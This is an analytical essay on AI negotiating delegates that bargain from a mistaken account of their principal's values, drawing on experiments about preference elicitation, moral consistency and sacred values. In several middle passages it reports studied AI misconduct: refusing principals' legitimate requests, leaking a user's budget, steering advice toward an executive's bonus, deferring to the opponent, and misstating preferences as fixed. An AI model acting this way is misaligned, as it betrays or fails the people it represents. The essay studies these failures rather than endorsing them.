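# When AI delegates negotiate from a wrong account of their principal's values

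## What does it mean to negotiate well for the wrong values?

In automated negotiation, software makes and answers offers for at least one side. Firms already use it for routine purchasing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has used language-model negotiators from the company Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Project Deal, a trial by the AI developer Anthropic, the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings without anyone approving the individual deals. Any such system needs an account of what the person or firm it represents wants, and it will bargain just as hard if that account is wrong.

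Suppose the owner of a small clothing shop has an AI system negotiate the renewal of her yearly contract with a supplier. She cares about price, but she cares most that independent inspectors can audit the factories that sew the shirts. The system's instructions reverse that order. Audits cost the supplier money and interrupt production, so it offers a generous discount to be rid of them. The system negotiates a slightly larger discount, accepts, and reports a very good result, which it is according to those instructions. The owner now has a cheap contract with a supplier whose factories nobody inspects, though she would have paid well above the old price to have them inspected.

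The shop owner is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf a negotiation takes place. The AI system is her *delegate* (most of the literature says "agent"). The delegate works from a *value specification*, which here is a page of typed instructions but could also be a set of numbers, a list of limits or a model learned from her past orders. A *specification error* is a difference between the specification and what she values. In this case, the instructions reverse her ranking of price and audits.

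Price and audits are *issues*, matters the contract has to settle. A *weight* is a number for how much an issue counts relative to the others, and the delegate puts a large weight on price and a small one on audits. The owner's *no-deal value* is how much her outcome is worth to her if the talks fail. Suppose another wholesaler would sell her more expensive shirts from inspected factories. She would be happy with that option, so she should refuse any contract that is worth less to her. Because the delegate gives price so much weight, it rates the option as poor and signs a contract she would have refused.

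A *trade across issues* means giving way on an issue one values less in return for gains on one that one values more. Skilled negotiators look for such trades because both sides can gain from them. The delegate thought it had made one when it gave up the audits for the discount, but the owner valued the audits more than the discount. An *efficient agreement*, which economists call Pareto efficient, is one that nobody can improve for one party without making the other worse off. The signed contract may well be efficient by the delegate's weights, but it is not efficient by the owner's if the supplier would have been no worse off with audits at a higher price that she would gladly have paid.

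### Wrong specification, bad bargaining, divided loyalty

A delegate can fail its principal because its specification of the principal's values is wrong, because it bargains badly from a correct one, or because it pursues somebody else's interest. A delegate that negotiates well for the wrong values has only the first problem. The three problems are easy to confuse because they all end in a bad contract, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

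Liang and Xu come close to isolating bad bargaining from misunderstood values. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over quantities and payments in a supply contract, and they put the profit formulas in the prompts, so the models had little room to misunderstand what each principal wanted. The weakest tier of models still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. This failure seems to become rarer as models improve, and software can catch much of what remains by recalculating the profit before anyone signs. That check would not help the shop owner, because it would use the wrong weights.

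Telling the other side too much is also bad bargaining. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much such a disclosure can hurt the result. A simple rule-based delegate kept on average 70% of the gain available to it, but kept none when it added one sentence stating its limit. This loss is an upper estimate, because Liu's scripted opponent exploits every disclosure and language models in that role often fail to.

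Divided loyalty can start with the system's developer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) borrows the legal idea of a fiduciary, someone who must act for another's benefit, and finds a conflict of interest wherever a developer both profits from keeping users engaged and controls how the system responds to them. Divided loyalty can also start with someone in the client's organisation. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model advising on whether to end a research programme. Ending it would raise operating income above the target on which the chief executive's bonus depended. The model worked this out in its reasoning, then argued for moving the money elsewhere, citing sunk cost and near-term return. The paper does not claim that the model recognised a conflict and hid it.

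A delegate may even wrongly serve the opponent's interests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that training on human ratings disposes models to defer to whoever is talking to them, which in a negotiation is the opponent. In their example, a buyer asks for the lowest price on a used car and the seller's delegate gives it. Nine of the 13 models they tested failed the principal in fewer than a fifth of trials. Three failed in more than half, almost entirely by refusing the principal's legitimate requests. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells a service that negotiates bills by telephone.) One cannot tell from a transcript alone whether the car delegate bargained badly or was serving the buyer, and much of this work blurs that distinction.

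*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes alignment (how closely the delegate's preferences match the principal's) from capability (how well the delegate pursues the preferences it has). The paper defines them so that any degree of one can occur with any degree of the other. A wrong specification and a divided loyalty both count as misalignment under this definition, but they are worth separating because a loyal delegate with a wrong specification will change course as soon as somebody corrects it, while a delegate that serves another interest may not.

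Tests of loyalty mostly don't check whether the delegate's specification of its principal's values is correct. Liu scores delegates on duties from agency law, such as keeping confidences and staying within one's authority, in disputes over refunds and bills and in private sales. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and 48% of the agreements they reached breached at least one duty. The models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so the best current systems would probably do better. But in every check, Liu assumes that the principal's *mandate*, what she has authorised the delegate to agree to without asking, correctly states what she wants. A delegate that gave up the audits in exchange for a discount, under a mandate that mentioned only price, would pass every check.

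### From what she values to what is signed

Four steps separate the owner's values from the contract. She says something about what she values, the delegate or its designer encodes what she said, the delegate makes offers based on that encoding, and one offer becomes an agreement.

People leave things out when they say what they want. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that must learn a user's wishes during a conversation, allows for preferences that users withhold, have only half formed, or do not know they have until something brings them out. The owner may have typed "competitive price" because that is what purchasing software appears to be for. Her answers also depend on what she is asked. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a shopping platform that earns more on one product and therefore asks the customer only about the feature in which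 that product excels. Even if she answers truthfully and the recommender follows her answer, she can end up with an inferior product because nobody asked about the feature she cared about more. The paper tests this on synthetic shoppers and makes no claim about real consumers' losses, but it shows how a platform's choice of questions can give a faithful recommender the wrong specification.

Encoding can distort even an accurate statement of the owner's values. "Factory conditions matter a lot to me" may become a modest weight, or a preference when she meant a requirement. In older systems, she filled in a table of weights, which she could at least inspect. With a language model, she writes ordinary sentences, and the model turns them into priorities internally, where she cannot inspect them.

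Some departures from the principal's values at this step are deliberate. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can write more patience into its delegate's prompt than it really has. In their experiments, the two sides' announced patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how they divided the gains. This is still a gap between specification and values, but it is less troublesome than an error the principal doesn't know about, because she chose it and can undo it.

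A delegate may also misstate a correct specification to the other side. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) catalogues behaviours including "preference hardening", in which the delegate presents a soft preference or a fallback as an absolute constraint. The owner might accept audits every second year, but her delegate tells the supplier that yearly audits are a fixed condition, and the supplier leaves. This sometimes works as a bluff, so it is hard to count as an error without knowing how the talks ended.

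At the last step, the delegate can get an offer's terms wrong or treat a lapsed offer as open, and the same catalogue includes both errors. Liu records cases in which a delegate asks the principal to approve an amount that the other side has not offered. In 30% of situations, he also has his simulated principal tighten her limit partway through, to catch delegates that sign under the old limit.

Specification errors arise when the owner states her values and when the system encodes what she said. No later step is designed to detect them. The delegate judges its offers and the final agreement against the encoded specification, so even if it negotiates without mistakes, the contract will contain the same error.

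### How an ethical priority differs from a taste

If the delegate got the owner's taste in colours wrong, she would have shirts she dislikes, and the loss would be hers. When it gets the audits wrong, the loss falls on the people who sew the shirts, who are not party to the contract and have no delegate of their own. The owner's satisfaction is a fair test of whether the agreement suits her taste, but not of whether it gets the audits right, because she could be content with a cheap contract she never looked into while the thing she cares about goes undone.

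Some ethical priorities forbid certain trades. Psychologists speak of sacred values, which *The price of your soul* defines as values that people resist trading off against others, particularly against money. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, notes that communities can hold secular values, such as rights or health, in the same way. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* describes the outrage that usually follows when people learn that someone has put a price on human lives, for instance when a company does so to decide whether to recall a dangerous car. Many ethical priorities are less strict. The owner might accept fewer audits for a better price but refuse, at any discount, a supplier that employs children. A weight can express how much the number of audits matters to her, but her refusal has to be expressed as a limit that applies whatever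 the discount.

She may also not have worked out whether inspectors should announce their visits, or whether she would leave a supplier that fails an audit if the same workers would lose their jobs. She has probably never had to choose, and she may not be able to answer if asked directly. *AcCoRD* includes preferences that direct questions don't elicit, because the user can recognise and state them only after the assistant has shown her relevant facts. This is rarely a problem with price, because she already knows she would rather pay less.

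Hardly any research on delegates covers ethical priorities of this kind. Liang and Xu study profits and Liu studies consumer disputes and sales, while the work on sacred values concerns people deciding for themselves. The mechanics of bargaining from a given specification should carry over from money to ethics, but error rates for prices can't be used to estimate how often a delegate will misstate an ethical priority.

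### The assumption of a known utility function

Computer scientists have worked on automated negotiation since the 1980s, and for most of that time they took the principal's values as given. They represented those values as a utility function, which assigns each possible agreement a number for how much a party wants it. Then they studied which offers to make, when to accept, and how to guess at the other side's function.

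Jennings and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, observed that people find it extremely hard to define consistent preferences over outcomes. They thought game-theoretic methods might work well for someone buying a particular CD as cheaply as possible, but much less well when there were several issues to negotiate. They found "virtually no work" on how a user could instruct software to negotiate for her. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (2014) was an early attempt to manage without a complete account of the user's preferences. Its software works from a partial ordering of the options and returns a shortlist, so the user can still apply considerations that nobody had formalised in advance.

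Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, turned the gap into a research agenda. They asked why truly autonomous negotiators were still so rare outside the laboratory. Part of their answer was that researchers had developed different abilities separately. Some programs could run unsupervised, others could choose their own tactics, and others supported a human negotiator, but none did all three. They noted that work on tactics "often considered" the user's preferences "externally given". They concluded that the field still lacked trusted and sustained representation, and they named three open challenges. The first was knowledge of the domain and of the user's preferences, followed by a long-term perspective and user trust. Sixteen years after Jennings and colleagues had raised the need to find out what the user wants with as little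 bother to her as possible, they found it "for the most part still unaddressed".

The paper gives many reasons to doubt that users have a complete specification of their preferences in mind. Users are often unwilling or unable to answer a system's questions at length. Their answers depend on framing, such as whether the same outcome is presented as a loss or a gain. Whether they accept an agreement depends partly on whether they lost face or felt heard during the negotiation. Their preferences also change over weeks or months, so a delegate that relies on old answers will pursue wishes its user no longer has. Baarslag and colleagues add that people may judge an agreement that combines money with a sacred value to be substantially worse than its parts considered separately.

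The model in Baarslag and Kaisers's *The value of information in automated negotiation* (2017) assumes that the user's preferences are unknown and that the user finds questions a nuisance. A 2020 literature review, *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, still listed preference elicitation and user trust among the barriers to adoption.

By then the field's yearly contest had taken up the challenge. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. Each program received only a ranking of some possible agreements, and the organisers used the full utility function behind that ranking to score whatever it agreed to. The best of 21 programs averaged a utility of 0.76 and the worst 0.32. The organisers concluded that a program can reconstruct enough of the function from partial information,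 and they planned to let the next year's entrants ask for more in exchange for a penalty. That is encouraging when there is a complete and consistent set of values to reconstruct, as there always was in the contest, because a formula had generated every ranking. The shop owner's remarks about audits don't come from a formula, and nobody has a full utility function with which to score her contract.

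## Why do people's instructions fail to say what they value?

One way to test a specification without a complete account of a person's values is to have a delegate choose for her, have her make the same choices herself, and count how often the two agree. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran this test with 267 people choosing between lotteries. The stakes were money, and the experiment didn't involve negotiation or ethics, so it bears only indirectly on audits. But it isolates the step where a person puts what she wants into words, which every delegate that works from a prompt depends on.

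### Past choices compared with written instructions

Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a modest prize for certain or a good chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions, in their own words, for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing, had to stay on the page for at least a minute, and knew that the system's decisions could determine their bonus. Ellis and Huang showed them no sample instructions, to avoid influencing what they wrote. Participants then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare the system's predictions with these choices.

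Ellis and Huang set up two delegates for each participant, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the participant's 13 earlier choices and predicted 74% of the new ones. The other received the participant's written instructions and predicted 71%. The 71% is, if anything, too high, because the researchers had dropped six people whose instructions were useless, including two who had submitted nothing and one who had written "select A".

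The three-point gap is larger than it looks, because a delegate with no information about the participant already got 65% right. The instructions added six points to that, and the choices added nine. Two earlier choices from harder pairs were enough to match a whole set of written instructions. Two choices from pairs in which one lottery was plainly better only brought the delegate to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way, so they reveal little about the participant. Even on these easy pairs, the delegate with instructions was wrong 5% of the time, compared with 1% for the delegate with choices.

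Prose can convey people's preferences about risk, but most participants' prose didn't. Ellis and Huang gave Claude each participant's 13 choices and the directions the participants had received, and had it write the instructions instead. A fresh delegate that saw only Claude's text predicted 73% of the new choices, significantly better than with the human text and statistically no different from having the choices themselves. Claude wrote 1,546 characters on average, and the participants wrote 239. Writing a good description isn't trivial for a machine either. When the researchers repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a delegate using its descriptions predicted only 71% of the choices, while GPT-5.4 working from Claude's descriptions predicted 74%.

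Ellis and Huang conclude that the participants had difficulty articulating their preferences. The participants may also not have known their preferences. Claude's text summarized a pattern in 13 choices, and a participant who had never noticed the pattern could not have written it down, however articulate she was. The delegate gets a poor specification in either case. A participant needs help with writing if she knows what she wants, but if she doesn't, she needs to see her own choices.

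Written instructions did worst for people whose choices broke the standard theory of choice under risk. Many people who prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one switch to the larger prize when both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Under expected utility theory, a person weighs how much she wants each prize by its probability, so dividing both chances by the same number should not change her choice. The experiment gave each participant four opportunities to make a switch that the theory rules out. The two delegates performed about equally well for people who never did. Each switch lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the delegate given instructions and by 2.6 points for the delegate given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch have more complicated preferences, which take more explaining in instructions but are already reflected in their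 choices.

Participants could not tell which method worked better for them. Before making the second set of choices, each had to pick one of the two delegates to act for them. Excluding participants for whom the two did equally well, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. The problem was mistaken expectations rather than carelessness, since 82% picked the delegate they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the delegate with their written instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. The better method also varied by person, with the choices working better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%. A principal's confidence in her own prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is good.

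### The same goal in different words

Participants in the lottery experiment each had their own preferences, whereas Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), gave everyone the same goal and studied how much negotiation results still depended on who wrote the instructions. Their evidence concerns only price.

The participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for a delegate that would buy a used Toyota Camry, and another for a delegate that would sell it. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price between these no-deal values left both sides better off, and the participants' bonuses grew with their share of the $4,000 difference. They saw examples of good and bad playbooks beforehand. Before submitting their own, they could simulate as many negotiations as they liked, an opportunity most people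 who type a prompt don't have. Their delegates then bargained with those of other participants over several rounds.

The outcomes varied widely, with one cluster at zero gain and another at an even split. Language models produce somewhat different results even from identical prompts, but Imas and colleagues found that this randomness did not account for most of the variation. The text of the prompts, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63% of the variation. The writers' measured characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17%. The delegates had no access to those characteristics, so the characteristics must have affected the outcomes through what people wrote.

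Other participants bargained over the same car in person, with the same values at stake. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, outcomes were if anything more dispersed when delegates negotiated, even though the same model bargained for everyone. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, also titled *Agentic Interactions*, people bargaining for themselves most often split the gains evenly, and there was a gender gap in both settings, but in opposite directions. Someone who bargains well in person may therefore do badly when instructing a delegate.

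Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an AI system so that it pursues one's own objective. Ellis and Huang found a hint of this, as written instructions fell less far behind for participants who were more comfortable with AI tools. Differences in fluency could create inequality, because people who want the same thing from the same model would get different amounts. Better models made little difference to the results, but Bronevetsky's notes include the expectation that outcomes will grow more alike as developers train models specifically for negotiation, since such models should respond more to the principal's main aims and less to her phrasing.

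The paper also coins the term "specification hazard". Economists have long studied what happens when a principal hires a person whose interests differ from hers. No contract can cover every situation, so she designs incentives, such as a commission, that give the person a reason to act well in the situations the contract leaves out. A prompt is also an incomplete contract, but a commission won't motivate a language model, which fills the gaps according to its training. The principal can't inspect the objective that this training produced. Imas and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to depend less on well-designed incentives and more on whether the system's objective matches the principal's.

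Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, take the car experiment to suggest that prompts are "carriers of human heterogeneity". It is less clear how much of that heterogeneity is specification error. The participants all knew that they wanted money and how much each price was worth to them, so a playbook that produced a poor result more likely gave bad advice on tactics than misstated what its writer valued. The experiment still gives reason for concern about values, because wording changed the results a great deal even though the goal was simple and the writers could rehearse. The shop owner would have the same trouble with tactics and would also have to explain what she wants.

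### Giving the same moral answer twice

Ellis and Huang could treat a participant's later choices as the truth the delegate was supposed to predict. With ethical priorities, it is less obvious that a person's later answer is the truth, or that it will match her earlier one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how often the two answers match. Their study is about who should get a kidney when there is only one, and it involves no bargaining.

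In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients, each described by eight characteristics, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. These people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Even someone answering at random could not exceed 50%, because a person's usual answer is the one they give at least half the time.

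People changed their answers most often in close cases. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the characteristics were evenly divided. Those who considered more characteristics also changed their answers more often. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, because they vary with how hard a person found the case and how she approached it.

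The wavering made people harder to represent. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict each participant's choices. Error rates were between 5 and 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, depending on the kind of model. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more time passed since training.

These findings don't show that people lack moral views. Most answers in the kidney study stayed the same, and *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments* (Faiciuc, 2025) reports even more consistency. Faiciuc gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma, in which sacrificing one person would save others, and raised and lowered the number of lives saved. Most participants answered consistently throughout. The remaining 24.6% either changed their answer at some threshold or gave answers that depended on the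 order of the numbers. Changing at a threshold isn't inconsistent either, because a person can reasonably think that the sacrifice is justified to save a hundred people but not to save five. Only answers that depended on order would make it hard for a delegate to say what the person thinks.

### When the question shapes the answer

Some psychologists hold that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recall one they already have. The idea owes much to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found in the 1970s that people would choose one of two gambles yet put a higher price on the other. If people were merely reporting stored preferences, choosing and pricing should have produced the same ranking.

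Moral judgments can reverse in the same way, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) showed in *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 participants. The acts they described included killing a person directly to save many others and killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. Participants judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated each act separately, but the indirect killing to be worse when they considered the two side by side. A plausible explanation is that the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate without a comparison, while the directness of a killing is striking by itself. The ranking also depended on whether people rated the acts, chose between them, or did a matching task, in which people typically supply the figure that would make two options equally good. Landy and colleagues conclude that moral judgments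 are "at least sometimes constructed in the moment".

If that holds for less extreme matters, whoever designs a delegate's intake questions helps shape the principal's values. A form that asks the shop owner to rate "yearly audits" from one to ten could produce a different priority from one that shows her two complete contracts side by side. In an interview, like those that began Project Deal, the questions also have to take some form. The platform in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* has a commercial motive for slanting the questions, but a designer without one still has to choose a format and may not know that the choice matters.

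Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been constructing their preferences, working out what mattered to them as they answered, in which case their later answers are the better guide to what they value. But they may also have been getting tired, which would make the early answers better. Keswani and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

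### Can a delegate misstate a value that isn't settled?

One may object that if a principal's values depend on the day and on how the question is asked, a specification has nothing definite to get wrong. A delegate that gives audits a small weight would then be no more mistaken than one that gives them a large weight, because each would have picked one of several answers the principal might have given.

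The objection seems right for fine distinctions. The owner may have no view on whether yearly audits are worth 4% or 5% on the price of a shirt until somebody asks her, and her answer may change by the next week. A designer who works hard to pin down that number is probably wasting effort. A delegate that treats the number as exact may even do harm, because it could trade away something else the owner wants for a gain that comes only from false precision.

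But a person can waver within a range and still be firm about what lies outside it. Suppose the owner, asked on ten different days, would insist on between one and three audits a year. A contract with no audits conflicts with all ten answers, so the delegate that signed it made an error, even though nobody can say exactly how many audits she wants. The kidney study is consistent with this, since people wavered least when nearly everything favoured one patient. The owner's refusal to buy from a supplier that employs children is an even clearer case. She would state it on any day, however the question was worded, and if it is missing from the prompt, she either forgot to include it or thought it was too obvious to mention.

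This reply depends on the owner's commitment being as firm as it sounds. People sometimes declare a principle before they know what keeping it would require, and she might soften hers on learning that no affordable supplier can guarantee it. To find out, someone would have to tell her this and ask again. If she still refuses, a specification that omits her refusal is wrong.

She may also change her mind for a good reason. After reading that factories prepare for announced inspections, she might decide that only unannounced ones are worth paying for. Keswani and colleagues would call this a legitimate change, as opposed to one caused by fatigue or inattention. A specification that used to be right is then wrong, and the delegate has to be able to tell the two kinds of change apart. Unstable moral answers therefore make some errors hard to define and also create new ones.

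### From lotteries and prices to audits

People probably also have difficulty writing instructions about ethics. Participants in the lottery experiment left out useful information even though they could see their earlier choices on the screen and had money at stake. An owner writing about factory conditions usually has no such list of decisions, so there is little reason to expect her instructions to be more complete. She is also unlikely to judge her own prompt better than they judged theirs. Neither experiment shows how large these problems would be for ethical priorities.

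Showing a delegate past choices worked for lotteries but carries over less well to the owner's orders. Ellis and Huang chose their lottery pairs to reveal people's attitudes to risk, whereas nobody designed the owner's past orders to reveal her views on audits. If every supplier she could afford was uninspected, or if she didn't know which ones were inspected, her orders don't show how much she cares about inspection. If she bought the cheapest shirts in a bad month and regretted it, they are misleading. Her refusal to buy from employers of children shows up in the record only if such a supplier once made her an attractive offer, but one sentence in a prompt would convey it. For firm commitments, then, stating them may well work better than showing past choices, the reverse of the average result for lotteries, though none of these experiments tested this.

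Success is also harder to define. Ellis and Huang scored a delegate by how often it chose what the participant later chose. They acknowledge that this becomes difficult when stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because people give in to immediate temptation or say what sounds good. Ethical priorities are an obvious case. Someone who says that working conditions matter and then buys the cheapest shirt may be exaggerating how much she cares, or she may care and fail to act on it. A delegate scored on matching her purchases would learn to ignore working conditions and would be rated accurate for doing so. The score also treats all mismatches alike, so a wrong choice in a near-tie between two lotteries counts as much as a wrong choice about something the person cares about deeply.

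If an owner supplies both her instructions and her order history, the delegate has to decide which to rely on when they conflict. Ellis and Huang looked at cases where the two kinds of information led to different predictions, which happened about a quarter of the time. Given both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how the two companies train their models. If the same pattern held for purchasing, an owner who asked for audits after years of buying uninspected shirts could find that the same request counted for less after she switched to another company's model.

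## What is lost when an ethical priority is put into a form a delegate can use?

Suppose the shop owner knows what she values and truthfully says that she wants no forced labour in her supply chain. Her delegate can't act on that until someone turns it into a weight, a hard limit, a place in a ranking of issues or a sentence in a prompt, and each of these forms loses something different.

An ethical priority loses some of its meaning in whichever form the principal gives it to a delegate. Forced labour happens in workshops, but a delegate can only negotiate the terms of a contract, so it needs a stand-in such as audit coverage, the share of workshops that independent inspectors visit. Inspectors can miss forced labour, and a workshop they don't visit may treat its workers well.

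Say the supplier uses 50 workshops and offers three contracts. The last column gives each contract's score if the designer weights audit coverage at 0.7 and the discount at 0.3.

| Contract | Workshops inspected | Discount | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 of 50 | none | 70 |
| Near-full | 49 of 50 | 10% | 83.6 |
| Cheap | 30 of 50 | 20% | 72 |

### A weight is a price

To get these scores, the delegate rates both issues from 0 to 100, where 100 means full coverage or the largest discount on offer, here 20%. It multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. Ten points of coverage therefore add 7 to the total, as do about 23 points of discount, so the delegate will leave five more workshops uninspected in return for a further 4.7% off the price.

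The owner may have thought that a weight of 0.7 expressed a strong commitment, but the cheap contract, with 20 uninspected workshops, still beats the full one. If her commitment is absolute, she objects to having any exchange rate at all, and changing the weights only changes the rate. A very large weight can lead to the same choices as a refusal. At 0.99, even the full 20% discount doesn't make up for one uninspected workshop. But this works only because the discount is capped and workshops come in whole numbers. It also means that price hardly affects the delegate's decisions.

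The same weights also imply a different rate whenever the range of offers changes. If the largest discount were 40%, ten points of coverage would trade for a 9.3% discount. An owner who says that audits are "70% of what matters" has not said which of these rates she would accept, and she probably wasn't thinking of either. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, notes that people often judge the value of a good by its importance and ignore how much of it is at stake.

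Numbers can mislead even when they rank every option correctly. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two parties must agree on a point between 0 and 1. One wants 0, the other wants 1, and each party's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, is the halfway point. If the first party's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, that party still ranks all the points in the same order, but the solution moves to about 0.6, further from what it wants.

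Gupta and colleagues observe that people may know which outcome they want and still have trouble putting a number on it. Their proposed mediator only asks each party whether it prefers a new proposal to the current one. This would spare the principal from inventing weights, but it would not accommodate an absolute refusal, because the method assumes that each party's cost changes smoothly from one proposal to the next.

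### Values that people refuse to price

Psychologists have studied such refusals since the 1990s, under the name of sacred or protected values. Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. An owner with such a rule would think it wrong to buy from a workshop that uses forced labour even if her order made no difference to the workers.

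People can object to someone even weighing a trade-off, whatever that person decides. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) uses "taboo trade-off" for an exchange of something sacred for something like money. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. They were most outraged when he thought about it for a long time and chose the other needs. But even when he saved the boy, outrage averaged 3.4 on a seven-point scale if he hesitated first, compared with 1.5 if he did not.

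A delegate that uses weights makes this kind of comparison every time it scores an offer. People may mind less when software makes the comparison, but the experiment didn't test this. Getting the weights is a more practical difficulty. A designer who asks the owner what discount would make up for a little forced labour may get an angry answer or none, and people with the firmest commitments seem most likely to respond this way.

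A designer also cannot assume that everyone has the same taboos. In another of the experiments, trade in things like body organs, votes and adoption rights outraged liberal, conservative and socialist students but barely bothered libertarians.

Some refusals soften when people think about them. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". They asked 50 students which of 13 acts they would never accept, however great the benefits. For buying clothes from a manufacturer that puts young children at sewing machines, 36% said never, but 71% of that group could imagine a benefit that would justify it when the interviewer asked them to. Across all 13 acts, though, thinking of an exception led people to withdraw only about 10% of their absolute answers. The effect was larger in a later experiment, where the same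 kind of challenge reduced absolute answers from 48% to 34%, while unchallenged answers hardly changed.

The exceptions people allow do not necessarily show that the owner's refusal is just a large weight. In the later experiment, most of the exceptions people thought of traded like for like, such as lives for lives, though the researchers had asked about such trades beforehand, which may have suggested them. Someone who would tolerate child labour to save children from starving has not said she would tolerate it for a discount. Baron and Leshner also point out that a value can stay strong after it yields, because only a very large benefit would outweigh it.

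Evidence on rewording is also mixed. According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. However, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that framing in environmental scenarios affected people with few protected values but not people with strong ones. None of these studies involved a delegate or a contract negotiation, but they suggest that a designer should ask the owner about exceptions before deciding whether to encode her refusal as absolute.

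### A hard limit can reject a good contract

A hard limit forbids the delegate to sign any contract that fails a test, which here requires at least 50 inspected workshops. This suits a rule about actions, because it restricts what the delegate may do in the owner's name, however large the discount. Of the supplier's three offers, only the full contract passes.

The drawback of this firmness is that all failures count the same. Perhaps the uninspected workshop in the near-full contract opened last month and will be inspected in three weeks. The owner would gladly take the 10% discount and wait, but the limit rules it out. If the supplier withdraws the full contract, the delegate has to walk away. The limit also doesn't apply to what the owner does after the talks fail. If her only other source has 45 inspected workshops out of 50, the limit will have cost her money and left her with worse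 inspection coverage.

Loosening the limit to a minimum of 48 workshops leaves the delegate with no reason to prefer 50 to 48. It would give up two inspections for a trivial discount unless coverage also carries a weight. The owner can use a limit to forbid outcomes, but not to express what she wants more of. *No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that protected values were more often associated with an obligation to act than with a prohibition. An owner who feels such an obligation to bring more workshops under inspection needs a delegate that pushes for more inspections.

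The largest difficulty is uncertainty. No inspection can rule out forced labour completely, so a limit of zero risk would reject every supplier. Most people with absolute commitments don't seem to mean anything that strict. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked about policies with harmful side effects, such as a ten-year-old working 60 hours a week in a garment factory. Across ten such harms, people who had called a harm unacceptable at any risk still accepted the policy more than half the time when the chance of a single case was one in ten million. They accepted it less often as the probability or the number of cases rose. A usable limit therefore needs a threshold of risk, which the owner didn't state and may never have considered.

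### A strict ranking never lets price count

Under a strict ranking, or lexicographic ordering, the delegate compares contracts on the most important issue and considers the next issue only to break a tie. If audits rank above price, it prefers a contract with full audits to one with nearly full audits, and prefers either to the cheap contract. Unlike with a hard limit, the delegate can still pick the best available contract when none is perfect. The designer has to specify separately when it would be better to have no contract.

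But a ranking sets no level at which coverage is good enough, so the delegate would pay double for the shirts to get from 49 inspected workshops to 50. If it measured coverage finely enough, such as by inspectors' hours on site, two contracts would almost never tie, so price would hardly ever matter. Baron and Leshner argue more generally that a value with infinite utility "swamps everything else", and that nobody can spend all their resources on one thing. If forced labour is infinitely bad, the delegate also can't distinguish a supplier with a tiny risk of it from one with a large risk, because any chance of it is infinitely bad too.

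A designer can avoid some of this by ranking broad categories, such as "inspected within a year" and "not inspected", so that many options tie and price decides between them. But the category boundaries then raise the same problems as a hard limit.

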